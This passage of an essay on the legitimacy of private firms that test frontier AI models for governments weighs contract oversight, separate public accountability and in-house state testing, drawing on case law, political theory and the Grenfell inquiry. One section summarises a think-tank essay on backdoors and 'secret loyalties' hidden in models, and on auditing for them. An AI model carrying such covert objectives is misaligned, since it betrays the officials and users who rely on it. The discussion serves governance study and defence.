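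Under a firmer rule, members of the scientific panel may not work for a provider during their term, or have a contract with one, in a way that could affect their independence. The panel's rules, reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 10 Independence, impartiality and objectivity* (2025), also require members to serve as individuals and forbid them to delegate their responsibilities. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the appointment of 60 members for two-year terms. The Commission can appoint them directly as evaluators, or recruit evaluators through an open call, from a standing list, or through ordinary procurement.

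The Commission may end an expert's appointment if changed circumstances make it seriously doubt the expert's independence, or if the expert fails to protect confidential information. It may also do so if the developer proves "manifestly and unequivocally" that the expert does not meet the Act's criteria. Those criteria include the ability to work accurately, so a developer could in principle have a careless expert removed. But the regulation has no separate ground that lets the Commission dismiss an expert because its own staff think the work is poor. The Commission could add that ground to the expert's contract, and would be wise to, because otherwise the company under examination is best placed to start a dismissal for incompetence.

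A developer can also challenge a contractor's evidence. Before the Commission fines a developer, it must send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The developer's outside lawyers and technical experts can usually read the Commission's unredacted file, except its internal correspondence. They have the skill and motive to find mistakes in a test. In an emergency, however, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens proceedings if there appears at first sight to be an infringement. The developer has no right to see the file at that stage, so the soundness of the decision would depend heavily on whether the tester was right.

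These rules apply less clearly to the firms that won the AI Office's six lots. The European Commission sought "technical assistance" from them in 2025, a year before the regulation existed. The regulation allows the Commission to appoint experts through procurement, so FAR.AI's group, for example, could be appointed. But the independence rules cover experts appointed to carry out an evaluation, so they seem not to cover a firm that writes a test and helps choose the threshold but leaves officials to run the test. Only the firm's contract would govern its ties to developers. This is a weakness in the view that authority passes through the contract, because a firm that helps choose the threshold also helps set the standard.

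### American law on private power

The American constitution has no equivalent of Article 92, but the Supreme Court has decided several cases about how much public power a private body may hold. The starting point is *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936). Congress had allowed the producers of more than two-thirds of the nation's coal, together with representatives of more than half the miners, to set maximum working hours for the whole industry. Similar majorities in each district could set minimum wages. A company that refused to comply faced a punitive tax and lost its government business.

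The Court struck the scheme down, objecting that Congress had given power to private people whose interests "may be and often are adverse" to those of others in the same trade. A coal company with power over its competitors cannot be presumed disinterested, as an official can. The same worry would arise if Congress made a private evaluator's verdict binding and the evaluator also did business with some of the developers it judged.

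Congress tried again with an arrangement in which boards of coal companies would propose minimum prices and a federal agency could approve, reject or change them. In *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940) the Court upheld this because the boards worked under the agency's "authority and surveillance". The companies could still greatly influence prices, but only through the agency's decisions.

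The Supreme Court returned to the question in *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025). The commission runs a fund that subsidises telephone and internet services for poor and rural customers, schools, libraries and rural hospitals, and telecommunications companies have to pay into it. A private nonprofit, the Universal Service Administrative Company, forecasts the fund's income and costs every quarter, and the commission uses the forecasts to set the companies' contributions. Consumers' Research, a campaign group, argued that the commission had handed its power to the nonprofit.

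The Court disagreed by six votes to three. Justice Kagan's majority opinion describes a contractor with little discretion. The FCC appoints its board and approves its budget, and FCC rules determine who is eligible for subsidies and how to calculate them. The company "may not make policy", and if a rule is unclear, it has to ask the FCC for guidance. Anyone who objects to one of the company's actions can ask the FCC to review the matter from scratch. The FCC reviews the forecasts, changes them if necessary, and then sets the charge.

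The FCC therefore easily met most of the conditions for derived legitimacy. It had power from Congress, wrote the standards, made the decision and controlled the company. The Court also rejected a lower court's theory that two lawful delegations, from Congress to the FCC and from the FCC to the company, could be unlawful in combination. In the majority's view, an agency that exercises executive power may use a private body that only advises it. So the extra link that a contractor adds to Bovens's chain from voters to officials is not a constitutional defect.

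Consumers' Research also made an argument that matters more for AI, that the FCC approved the company's forecasts almost automatically. The Court replied that a private body's recommendations need only depend on the agency's approval, "regardless of how freely given". It added that a low rejection rate is hard to interpret, because the FCC and the company may have settled their differences informally before the forecasts were published, or the task may have been so narrow that there was little to dispute.

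This caution is sensible. If AISI never formally rejected an attack that Pattern Labs had devised, it might have been inattentive, or the two might have discussed the work every week. But the ruling supports contracted evaluators less than it first appears to. The company in the FCC case adds up figures and estimates costs under published formulas, whereas an evaluator of AI models may choose the tasks, the tools and how hard to test the model. The Court was also asking whether the FCC kept the legal power to decide. Officials who approve a report without understanding it have still used that power, which could satisfy the constitution, but the argument for derived legitimacy requires more than this, because officials must be able to check the work they answer for.

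Procurement rules add another limit. The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for federal purchasing, has long barred agencies from hiring contractors to perform "inherently governmental functions". The part on planning purchases has a subpart on them, listed in a law firm's copy (Schwabe, *Part 7*, 2025). The Federal Activities Inventory Reform Act of 1998 defines such a function as one so closely related to the public interest that government employees must perform it. The definition includes making value judgements on the government's behalf, but normally excludes gathering information for officials or giving them advice and recommendations.

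The government is rewriting the regulation to remove material that no statute requires, and *FAR Overhaul New Model Deviation Text for Parts 7, 24, and 44* announced new text for the part that contains this subpart. Agencies adopt the new text as "class deviations", or standing departures from the published rules, before formal rulemaking, according to *Decoding the FAR Overhaul*. The Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, adopted one deviation for all the revised parts in its *Procurement Memorandum 2026-06* (2025), effective 15 January 2026. The rewrite can change the wording of the procurement ban, but only Congress can change the definition in the 1998 Act.

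On that definition, an agency can lawfully hire a firm to test a model and report the results, but should not hire one to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. Helping to set a threshold is harder to classify, because it involves judging how much danger is acceptable but still counts as advice if an official can reject it. An official without technical staff may have no basis for doing so.

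### Scale AI's proposal

Scale AI, CAISI's partner in the DualChem chemistry test, wants to organise American evaluation in much the same way. Its *AI Is Moving at the Speed of Innovation* (May 2026) proposes that the government define the risks it wants to know about. Private evaluators would design and run the tests and report their findings to the government. Officials with subject expertise would interpret the findings and pass them on to other agencies, operators of critical infrastructure and industry. Developers would provide access under agreements made in advance and receive findings in return.

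Scale would profit from this proposal. It sells evaluations, and it describes outside evaluators as the "backbone" of the framework. It also says it has run similar arrangements with South Korea, the United Kingdom and other governments, and its post ends with an invitation to hire its team. The proposal may still be good, but it should be judged on its design, because Scale's assurance that risks would be "impartially evaluated" is weak evidence on its own.

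The design puts the government "at both ends", as Scale describes it, because officials choose the risks and decide what to do about them. This is a clear improvement on the testing service that Scale announced in 2025, which let the developer keep a bad score to itself. The design is less satisfactory on who sets the standard, because choosing "biological weapons" as a risk does not determine which tasks count or what score is worrying. Scale expects the government to "define the points of failure", which would settle who sets the standard if officials could do it without relying on the evaluator. The proposal contains nothing on how officials would check a test or replace a poor evaluator.

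Scale also argues that the framework "requires no new legislation", which would make it quick to set up. But one of its main complaints is that developers now control what gets tested and what gets disclosed. If developers still provide access by agreement, they can still refuse or set conditions. Scale concedes that Chinese developers would not provide access voluntarily, and wants the government to be able to test their models within days, presumably of release.

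### What AISI and CAISI can pass on

The AI Office can pass on to its evaluators a power that the legislature gave it. AISI and CAISI have less power to pass on. The British government set up AISI in November 2023 by administrative decision, as part of a ministry. British ministers can employ researchers, sign contracts and publish advice without an Act for each activity, as long as Parliament has voted the money. But they generally need an Act to compel a company to hand something over, so AISI's work on unreleased models has relied on agreements with the developers.

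CAISI has a firmer statutory basis for part of what it does. Congress has given its parent, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, duties in measurement and standards, and the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 added work on AI, including a voluntary framework for managing risk. These powers are for research and do not oblige a developer to submit a model for testing. According to Scale, CAISI has several agreements with developers for access to models before release. The classified testing under Executive Order 14409 is also voluntary for developers.

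The American government has stronger powers elsewhere. In 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents some control over industry, to order developers to report the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Even while it was in force, the power to require these reports came from the president's use of the Act, and the institute that tested models did not hold it.

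An agency cannot give a contractor more authority than it has. How much this limit matters depends on the job. SpecterOps needed no special power to build cyber ranges for AISI, because a ministry may buy a simulated network much as it buys any other software. Faculty's survey of ways to attack AI systems was ordinary research and needed none either. For such work, an agency's general authority to spend money on research is probably enough, even without a statute.

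Testing an unreleased model is different because the contractor needs permission from both the agency, which assigns the task, and the developer, which grants access to the model. The contract can pass on only the agency's permission. If the developer ends access early, forbids some tests or objects to a particular firm, the contractor has no public power to overrule it. In the EU, a developer that objects to an expert must give the Commission its reasons, and the Commission may reject them. Where access is voluntary, a developer can decline to cooperate.

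A defender of contracted evaluation could reply that an agency with little power needs little justification. Anyone could ignore the advice that AISI published after testing Mythos Preview. On this reasoning, a contractor that helps to produce advice needs only an adviser's legitimacy, which a ministry with a lawful budget can give it. This reply is fair for published advice, but it is less convincing when a minister adopts the finding as the government's own view and acts on it using other powers, such as those over national security or public purchasing. The evaluator then has much more influence than the testing agency's legal authority would suggest.

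The lack of a detailed statute also lets the executive change an agency's task. Ministers replaced "Safety" with "Security" in AISI's name, and the American center, which began as the US AI Safety Institute, has dropped the word too. An agency's purpose may shift without a legislative vote on which risks it should study, and its contractors' work will shift with it. Elected politicians are still in charge, so the agency remains accountable to voters through them. But legislators who object have no legal mandate to judge the change against, and have to rely on budgets, hearings and questions to ministers.

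## The view that evaluators need public accountability of their own

If ministers can change an agency's purpose without a vote, a contractor that answers only to the agency has to change with it, and neither has to explain the change to anyone outside the government. Some people conclude that an evaluator should have to explain its choices to a forum that the agency does not control, such as a legislature, a court or an oversight board, and face consequences if the explanation is poor.

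The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* offers some support for this view. AISI expected third-party evaluations to gain legitimacy from being independent and free of conflicts of interest. It meant independence from developers, and it counted governments, including itself, as third parties. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that legitimacy comes through the contract, because closer control by an agency strengthens a contractor's derived legitimacy but weakens its independence. If people trust an evaluator because nobody tells it what to find, they need some other assurance that it uses this freedom well.

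Supporters of separate accountability argue that contracts cannot settle the most important choices, that evaluators answer to several parties at once, and that the government has its own interests in the results.

### Choices that a contract cannot settle

Freeman (2000), in *The Private Role in Public Governance*, examined American nursing homes, private prisons and standard-setting bodies, where private organisations do much of the state's work. When agencies draft contracts for such work, detailed terms make the contractor easier to monitor, but loose terms let both sides adapt when conditions change. No contract can anticipate every situation, so the parties go on negotiating after they sign and may rely on the written terms only in a dispute. It is therefore hard to judge from the contract alone how accountable the contractor will be.

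AI evaluation has plenty of these unforeseen situations. The AI Security Institute (AISI) described three tiers of testing, starting with automated tests that take a few days. If these produce something concerning or surprising, testers spend one to two weeks on manual work. If that is worrying too, experts may spend several more weeks attacking the model or studying how much it helps people. Someone has to decide whether a result is surprising enough to continue. If the quick tests miss a capability, testers may never run the slower ones, and AISI considers it an open scientific question how often this would happen.

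Comparing models with people involves similar choices. Testers decide how expert the human participants should be, how long they get, whether they may use the internet and whether they have an incentive to do well. These choices affect whether a model "beats the experts". A contract could fix every detail in advance, but testers could not then respond to what they learned about the model.

Discretion alone does not show that a contractor should answer to a public forum. Bridge inspectors also decide where to look and when to stop, and they don't answer to one. But they work to published codes, and other engineers can tell whether they followed them. Evaluators of frontier models have much less established guidance, and AISI thought the science too young for a test to certify that a system is safe. An evaluator that decides which harms count, or what score is alarming, also has to judge how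 much danger people should tolerate, and technical skill gives it no special authority on that question.

The argument from discretion is therefore strong for a contractor that helps set thresholds, as in the AI Office's lots, and fairly weak for one that surveys lines of attack, as Faculty did. The agency could also answer the argument by setting the thresholds itself, if its staff know enough to do so.

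### Several masters at once

*Constructing and contesting legitimacy and accountability in polycentric regulatory regimes* (Black, 2008) examines fields in which the state is not the only regulator, such as forest certification and international accounting standards. A regulator in such a field needs acceptance from several audiences, which Black calls legitimacy communities. One audience may accept the regulator out of self-interest, another because it thinks the regulator's aims or procedures are right, and a third because it can't imagine an alternative.

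To win over one audience, an organization may have to give up something that another valued. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, wanted the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund to help enforce them. The two institutions disliked its blacklists of countries that did not comply, so the task force had to abandon the blacklists.

An evaluator could make the same kind of concession without its government customer noticing. If it needs a developer's goodwill for other work, and the developer dislikes a certain testing method, the evaluator might never propose that method to the agency. The agency could question everything the evaluator did and still not learn that the method had been left out.

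SecureBio, for example, has separate arrangements with the European Commission, CAISI and OpenAI. The Commission and CAISI can each ask about their own arrangement, but if all of SecureBio's tests shared a flaw, neither agency would be responsible for finding it on the other's behalf.

Black, adapting Bovens, describes three ways to assign accountability when many bodies share a task. One body can answer for all the others, every body can answer for the whole, or each can answer for its own part. People who believe the contract passes on the state's authority choose the first and have the ministry answer for everyone. This works for Faculty's survey, which had one customer, but no ministry can answer for a test that several governments rely on. The second would be unfair because it makes each evaluator answer for choices that others made. Supporters of separate accountability for evaluators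 generally choose the third. Even then, there may be nobody to answer for an error that comes from combining one body's range with another's token budget.

Accountants and engineers also have several clients, which weakens this argument. Agencies could solve much of the problem by requiring contractors to declare their other work and by sharing information with each other. AISI signed a memorandum of understanding with its American counterpart and began joint testing early on. But agencies can't easily provide a forum for people outside all these contracts, who may be harmed if every customer is satisfied with a bad test.

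### When the state has a stake in the answer

The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, argues that a government may not want to know everything about the models it tests. An FAI essay by Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman discusses objectives that someone could hide in a model. A "backdoor" makes the model do something covert under a particular condition. A "secret loyalty" makes it advance one actor's interests whenever it can. Officials and congressional staff use the same few models to draft memos and summarise bills, so even a slight slant could influence many decisions.

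Executive agencies have every reason to check AI models for loyalty to a foreign state or an AI company, but no such reason to check for loyalty to the executive itself. The executive also has a great deal of power over developers. It grants export licences for chips and brings antitrust cases, and in 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with four AI companies worth up to $200 million each. Dillingham and colleagues think officials might not have to ask for a biased model, since a company that wanted a contract could guess what they would like. FAI's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, another version of their essay, adds that the access the government needs to check a model also gives it a chance to shape the model's behaviour.

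Derived legitimacy faces a serious difficulty because a contractor investigates what the agency pays it to investigate. If no agency asks whether a model favours the executive, contractors will have no budget to find out. A contractor that discovered such a bias by accident would report it to the executive, which has the least reason to act on it.

However, the evidence is about incentives, and neither version of the essay identifies an administration that planted a loyalty in a model. The nearest precedent in either version is the Biden administration's pressure on social media companies to remove posts it considered misinformation. An appeals court found unconstitutional coercion, but the Supreme Court reversed the ruling because the challengers lacked standing to sue, without deciding whether the pressure was lawful.

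FAI also claims that every institution in a position to evaluate frontier models is part of the executive. That does not fit OpenAI's agreements of November 2026, which promise outside evaluators much more than the chance to query a model. Such access is important because, in an experiment that FAI describes, auditors found a goal that researchers had hidden in a model only when they had its weights and training data. But OpenAI sets many of the terms, and a developer that had biased its model to please officials would be unlikely to want outsiders to discover the bias. FAI is more hopeful, because if an official wants a secret loyalty built into a model, a developer that expects outside tests can reply that somebody would find it.

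Both versions of the essay propose that Congress create an evaluator outside the executive branch. One suggests the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress. The other mentions reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress until 1995. A private firm working for either would still have derived legitimacy, but it would come from the legislature. FAI's argument therefore supports giving evaluators a second public customer more than making them answer directly to the public.

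### Independent agencies after Trump v. Slaughter

An independent commission no longer looks like another way to keep evaluation out of the president's control. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) without claiming inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, the only grounds on which the law allowed him to remove a commissioner. The Supreme Court upheld the dismissal by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). The majority held that the FTC's powers to make binding rules, judge cases and sue companies are executive, so the president must be able to remove the people who use them. It also overruled what was left of *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), the precedent that had protected the commissioners.

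The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* predicts that the ruling will extend to other commissions with similar powers. FEDmanager's *Supreme Court Narrows 90-Year-Old Limits on Presidential Removal Power* quotes Slaughter's complaint that presidents can now replace "watchdogs" with "lapdogs". The majority, by contrast, argued that officials whom the president cannot dismiss do not answer to voters through him and often become more dependent on Congress. This is essentially the argument for Bovens's chain of delegation, with the president as an indispensable link.

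The ruling hardly changes CAISI's position, because CAISI was always part of the Commerce Department. But it limits what Congress could create in future. If Congress set up an AI commission that could both test models and punish developers, the president could probably dismiss its members at will. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that the decision will significantly erode neutral technical oversight by agencies, and proposes a federal clearinghouse to oversee private auditors. But if the clearinghouse exercised executive power, the president could probably dismiss its leaders at will too.

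The Supreme Court accepted that Congress may still establish independent agencies to assist with its own functions, and distinguished gathering information for Congress from enforcing the law. An evaluator that tested models the government had bought, and reported to Congress, would probably be permitted. One that forced a company to hand over an unreleased model might not be, because the majority treats carrying out a congressional mandate against private parties as executive power.

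A private contractor doesn't escape the president's control either. The president cannot dismiss its staff but can dismiss the senior officials who oversee its contract, and the government can generally terminate federal contracts for its own convenience.

### How far courts treat private bodies as public

Courts could hold contracted evaluators to public standards, without any new institution, if they treated the evaluators as public bodies. The English Court of Appeal took a large step in this direction in *R v Panel on Take-overs and Mergers, ex parte Datafin* (1987). The Panel ran the City of London's code on company takeovers but had no legal power from statute or contract. The court held that it could review the Panel's decisions because the Panel was performing a public duty and the government had chosen to rely on it. Datafin, a bidder whose complaint the Panel had rejected, lost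 on the facts. The court also expected to review most decisions after the event, so that companies could not use litigation to disrupt a takeover. The same restraint would suit a test that has to finish before a model's release.

*Datafin* would probably not apply to most contracted evaluators. The court distinguished the Panel from bodies whose power comes only from agreement, and a contractor's role comes from its agreement with the agency. The developer has usually agreed to the testing as well. The case would be more relevant if ministers allowed a company to release a model only after a private evaluator had passed it, because the evaluator would then be regulating developers much as the Panel regulated bidders.

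The Human Rights Act 1998 offers another route, since it binds private bodies when they perform "functions of a public nature". In *YL v Birmingham City Council* (2007), a company wanted to remove an 84-year-old woman with Alzheimer's disease from its care home. The council had contracted for her place and paid most of her fees. The House of Lords held by three votes to two that the Act did not bind the company, because the council had a public duty to arrange her care but the company provided it as a commercial business. A firm such as Pattern Labs, which sold research to a ministry, is in much the same position, and its work is further removed from any individual's rights. In 2008 Parliament reversed the result for publicly arranged residential care, and it could likewise impose public duties on AI evaluators.

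American courts are stricter about when a private body counts as a state actor. *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019) concerned a nonprofit that New York City had chosen to run public-access television channels. The nonprofit suspended two producers after they made a film critical of it, and they claimed it had violated their right to free speech. The Supreme Court ruled against them 5–4, holding that running the channels did not make the nonprofit a state actor because governments had not traditionally and exclusively done that work. Governments have not traditionally and exclusively tested AI models either, since developers and nonprofits also test them.

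The constitution can also apply when the government compels a private body's action or acts jointly with it. A contractor under close direction is therefore more likely to have constitutional duties than one with wide discretion, although supporters of public accountability worry most about contractors with wide discretion.

The Supreme Court's 2025 decision on the telephone subsidy fund allows an American agency to rely on a private adviser so long as the agency keeps the final decision. Under *Halleck*, the adviser will seldom have the agency's constitutional duties. *Outsourcing the Constitution and Administrative Law Norms* warns that such duties can be lost whenever governments outsource their activities.

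One drawback of extending judicial review to evaluators is that the most likely claimant is the developer, which has the money to sue, a clear interest in the finding and enough knowledge to attack the method. A member of the public who feared that a test was too lenient would find it much harder to show that the evaluator had wronged them in particular.

### Writing public duties into the contract

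Freeman proposes that governments use their contracts to spread public standards, with private organisations committing themselves to public goals in return for access to lucrative government work. She set out the idea in the *Harvard Law Review* in 2003, and *Extending Public Accountability Through Privatization* (Freeman, 2006) calls it "publicization". *The Contracting State* (Freeman, 2001) had already predicted growing pressure for government contracts to include public-law standards of fairness, rationality and accountability.

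An evaluation contract could require the firm to record why it chose a threshold and why it stopped testing, to consult people outside the field about which harms matter, and to answer questions from a legislative committee. AISI added nothing of this kind to the special terms of Faculty's 2024 order form.

The government's bargaining power depends on whether the firm needs the work and whether anyone else could do it. DSIT received 18 tenders for the contract that Rethink Priorities won, so it could have asked a lot of the winner. It had less bargaining power with Faculty in 2023, because it had declared that no other firm could supply the services. Some contracts are too small to be lucrative in Freeman's sense. SaferAI's review of AISI's methods cost under £64,000, and hearings and consultations could have used up much of that.

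Enforcement is also a problem, because an agency that would rather not discuss a finding will not take its contractor to court for failing to discuss it. Freeman considers letting affected people join the negotiations or sue under the contract, but asks who would choose them and whether their lawsuits would frustrate the government's aims. Nursing home residents are at least easy to identify, but when an evaluation tests whether a model helps people make biological weapons, practically everyone is affected and no obvious group can speak for them.

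Freeman's broader answer is "aggregate accountability", a mix of formal and informal checks. Agency oversight, professional norms, market pressure, a firm's own rules and third-party scrutiny might together be enough, even if each is inadequate alone. She observes that nearly all the arrangements she studied had formal oversight and would survive a constitutional challenge, but that this might not assure the public of fairness or sound policy.

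For AI evaluators, several parts of the mixture are still weak. The profession has only a voluntary standard, and few rival firms exist to provide market pressure. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) compared audit systems in finance, environmental protection and health, and concluded that audits were unlikely to make AI systems accountable unless the institutions around them were carefully designed. They were writing about outside scrutiny of companies that build or use AI, but a government contractor's work is no easier to scrutinise. Freeman also uses "legitimacy" to mean public acceptability, so overlapping checks could make an evaluator legitimate in this sociological sense without showing that it deserves people's trust.

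### Too many forums and too much exposure

Koppell's *Pathologies of Accountability* (2005) contains the best-known warning about adding accountability forums. Koppell studied ICANN, the private nonprofit that manages the internet's domain names, which was then working under an agreement with the US Commerce Department. People who wanted ICANN to be accountable meant different things by it. Some wanted it to be open or to suffer penalties for failure, while others wanted it to obey the government, follow rules, or respond to the needs of internet users. ICANN tried to meet these conflicting expectations and risked satisfying nobody, which Koppell called "multiple accountabilities disorder".

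An evaluator could easily develop the same disorder. The agency might order it to keep a dangerous result secret, a legislative committee might demand the result, and the public might expect a warning. Each demand is reasonable by itself, but the evaluator cannot meet all three.

ICANN's experience is a good reason to decide in advance which body has the final say on which questions. Black cites the legal scholar Michael Froomkin, who accepted ICANN as a technical coordinator but thought its decision-making was too closed for it to set broader policy. Accountability for evaluation could be divided similarly. The contractor would answer to the agency for the quality and security of its work, and to a legislative committee or oversight board only for choices about harm and risk that the agency had left to it. Most contractors would then have little to explain to the committee or board unless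 they had helped set thresholds, in which case they would have a lot to explain.

Public scrutiny may also make evaluators timid. Black reports in *Calling Regulators to Account* that a minority of scholars think demands for accountability can stop an agency from doing its job or create a culture of blame. An evaluator that expects a hostile hearing after each mistake may qualify its findings until they are useless to officials. It may also hesitate to raise an alarm, because a false alarm that delays a release angers the company at once, while a missed danger may go unnoticed for years.

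The evaluator may instead become political. Black's earlier paper describes how regulators can build legitimacy by conforming to the expectations of the audiences most likely to support them. An evaluator that depended on a congressional committee for protection might begin to study whatever worried the committee's members, even if other risks were more serious.

Questioning evaluators after a test, rather than during it, can reduce both dangers. Bovens distinguishes accountability from control, and a forum that hears explanations afterward has less opportunity to steer the test than one that can intervene while it is under way. A committee could also hear dangerous details in private. Some pressure would remain, because the evaluator would know that a hearing was coming. But answering only to an agency does not keep politics out either, since the agency may come under political pressure,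 as critics of CAISI's informal reporting to the White House fear.

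## The view that the state should test the models itself

The third view is that public servants should make any judgement important enough to need public accountability. Its supporters are also suspicious of contractors, but they reject the remedy of making contractors answer to more people. They argue on philosophical grounds that some acts stop being the state's own when a private agent performs them. They also make the practical argument that a government that stops doing technical work may lose the ability to tell good work from bad.

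### Acts that only officials can perform

Dorfman and Harel (2012), in *The Case Against Privatization*, wrote mainly about private prisons and mercenaries. Their argument does not depend on whether private guards treat prisoners worse than public ones do. It goes roughly like this:

1. Some uses of force are justified only by an end that belongs to the whole political community. Punishment condemns a crime, and soldiers fight for the public good.
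2. Force achieves such an end only if the act is the state's own.
3. A private agent can do exactly what the state orders, but the act is still the agent's own.
4. Private force of this kind therefore fails to achieve the end that would have justified it, however well the contractor behaves.

The third step depends on an account of what makes officials different, which the legal scholar Alexander Volokh describes in a critical review of the pair's later book (Volokh (2026), in *What's (Fundamentally) Wrong with Privatization?*). On this account, an official defers to the community's point of view instead of their own. Since nobody can consult the public about every decision, officials belong to a "community of practice" that works out together what the public interest requires. Politicians must also be able to guide that community and change its rules. A contractor's staff usually meet neither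 condition.

Testing an AI model doesn't punish anyone, and if a model takes over a simulated company network in three of ten attempts, the minister learns the same fact whoever ran the test. Dorfman and Harel don't give a complete list of the tasks that only the state can perform, and want each one examined separately. Judging a model too dangerous to release is a better candidate for such a task than running the test, because that judgment determines how much risk everyone must bear, and a firm has no standing to accept risk on everyone's behalf. The argument therefore supports having officials set the thresholds and make the decision, much as American law reserves inherently governmental functions for public employees. It gives officials little reason to build the simulated networks for the tests themselves.

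*Against Privatization as Such* (2015), a later paper by the same pair, makes a broader but weaker claim. It argues that shifting any public responsibility to a private body cuts citizens off from the decisions involved and erodes their sense of shared responsibility. This harm has to be weighed against the benefits of contracting, but it does not rule contracting out. Nobody would notice the harm by examining one contract at a time, because it builds up across many.

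Volokh objects that Dorfman and Harel's definition of an official doesn't exclude private firms. Dorfman and Harel concede that a firm's employees could count as officials if they met both conditions, but call this possibility "fantastic" because the firm would have to abandon its own purposes. Volokh replies that firms often accept demanding contracts if they are paid enough, and that a government could insist on the right to intervene at any point and to cancel without penalty. Pattern Labs, which met an AISI researcher every week, worked under a partly similar arrangement.

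The theory is also hard to apply to evaluation. It holds that an official's work is public because politicians can redirect it, but a finding that a minister can redirect is worth very little. Dorfman and Harel accept that some public bodies work better when politicians stay out. Model testing looks like an obvious case. But Volokh points out that once the theory allows this, it becomes hard to explain why a contractor with similar freedom is so different.

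### Judgement in everyone's name

The political philosopher Chiara Cordelli covers much more than force. Cordelli, in *The Privatized State* (2020), argues that a privatised government cannot rule legitimately, whether it contracts out prisons, welfare offices or financial regulation. Her starting point is Kant's idea that people are free only if they are not subject to another person's private will. They need a state to fix their rights and duties in the name of all. Laws leave gaps, however, and the officials who fill them also affect people's rights and duties. According to Volokh, Cordelli therefore sets three conditions for using such discretion:

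- **Authorisation:** a valid democratic mandate grants it.
- **Representation:** whoever uses it acts in the name of all.
- **Domain:** its use carries out the people's shared will and stays within the mandate.

Obeying a contract is not enough to satisfy the second condition. In the slides for a lecture, *Privatization, Representation, and Accountability*, Cordelli imagines a foreign spy who infiltrates the American government and does the job impeccably to avoid discovery. The spy follows the mandate but does not act in the government's name, because the job rules out the spy's reason for following it. An official who works only for the pay cheque does act in the government's name, because the job allows that reason.

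Cordelli's main real example is WorkOpts, a company that delivered welfare services for American states. Its contract required it to serve 1,200 people a year, including some who were hard to place in work, and to find jobs for 10 percent of everyone it served. It also had to make a profit of at least 8 percent. The managers cut the time caseworkers spent on each person and concentrated on those who were easy to employ. They met both targets, but nobody in the hard-to-place group found a job. Cordelli objects that the profit target determined how the managers interpreted the contract, although profit could never have been a reason for the state itself.

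An evaluator could fail in the same way. If an agency pays for a certain number of new tests, the firm could meet the contract by writing them all on subjects that are cheap to test, leaving the hardest dangers untested. Cordelli also counts a charity's duty to pursue its own cause as a competing obligation, so the problem extends to nonprofits. A nonprofit that exists to prevent catastrophe might set a threshold lower than the public would choose, and a firm hoping for a developer's business might set it higher.

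Cordelli's argument applies only where discretion changes people's rights or duties. AISI's advice after it tested Mythos Preview did not change anyone's rights or duties. When the European Commission requires a developer to withdraw a model, the developer's duties change, but the Commission makes that decision. A contractor that helps choose the score at which the Commission becomes concerned is an intermediate case. If officials usually adopt the contractor's suggestion, its private goals could affect when the Commission uses its power, and Cordelli's worry seems justified.

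Volokh again answers that governments can write better contracts, and that public employees have private goals too. Cordelli replies that a public office exists only because the public entrusted someone with a task, while a company has its own purposes before it signs a contract. That description fits WorkOpts better than it fits a small organisation founded to test dangerous models, whose staff may care more about the task than a civil servant on a short posting does. The philosopher Joseph Heath, in *Debating privatization*, criticises "industrial strength" Kantian arguments of this kind because some privatisations turned out well and others badly.

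Cordelli also argues, without relying on Kant, that contracting out creates a "vicious circle". When a state buys work that it used to do, skilled staff leave for the private sector and the remaining officials get out of practice. They become worse at supervising contractors, so they hire other contractors to do the supervising and lose still more skill. Volokh rightly objects that a claim about what tends to happen cannot show that privatisation is wrong in principle, but a ministry deciding whether to employ its own testers needs to know what tends to happen. The vicious circle also threatens purely technical work, to which the arguments about public character mostly don't apply.

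### The Building Research Establishment

In 1997 the British government privatised the Building Research Establishment (BRE), a state laboratory that did safety testing and had been the national centre for building science for 80 years. Inside Housing's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry diary week 25* explains that BRE then had to win commercial clients and bid for government research contracts. It tested insulation for the manufacturers Kingspan and Celotex, whose products builders later used on Grenfell Tower, a west London block of flats where a fire killed 72 people in June 2017.

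The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report* (2024) examined BRE's conduct. A trade site article, *Grenfell report exposes BRE post privatisation failings*, reprints its main findings on BRE. For many years before the fire, BRE was the only organisation in the country that could carry out the large-scale test for external cladding. It had also devised the test and published the criteria for passing it.

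The inquiry found that BRE gave manufacturers help that a neutral tester should have refused. In December 2007 a wall system containing Kingspan's insulation performed disastrously in a test. BRE staff told Kingspan privately that the insulation had gone on burning after the flame source went out, but the report said only that the system as a whole had not met the criteria, which was what Kingspan wanted. In February 2014 a Celotex system failed, and the manager of BRE's test hall advised the company on how to improve it, although he denied this to the inquiry. Celotex added magnesium oxide boards for the second test in May. The manager knew about them, but neither of the resulting reports mentioned them. BRE had never trained him in independence or impartiality. Inside Housing's *Failed by incompetence, calculated dishonesty and greed* quotes the inquiry's verdict that BRE "sacrificed rigorous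 application of principle to its commercial interests".

Manufacturers sponsored those tests, so the closest parallel in AI is an evaluation that a developer arranges. BRE's work for the government is a better comparison for evaluators that governments contract. The department responsible for building regulations hired BRE to investigate real fires, carry out research and draft changes to the official guidance on fire safety. The inquiry called the fire investigations "at best superficial" and found that BRE repeatedly declared the regulations effective without a proper basis. In 2001 BRE tested cladding panels with a polyethylene core for the department, but did not make clear to it how the panels had behaved or how dangerous they could be on tall buildings.

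The department could not easily notice any of this because it had no scientific advice of its own on fire safety. It depended on BRE to tell it what mattered, and BRE often didn't. This resembles the situation Cordelli describes. Close personal ties did not help either. A BRE employee spent years on secondment to the department, and the two organisations corresponded informally all the time.

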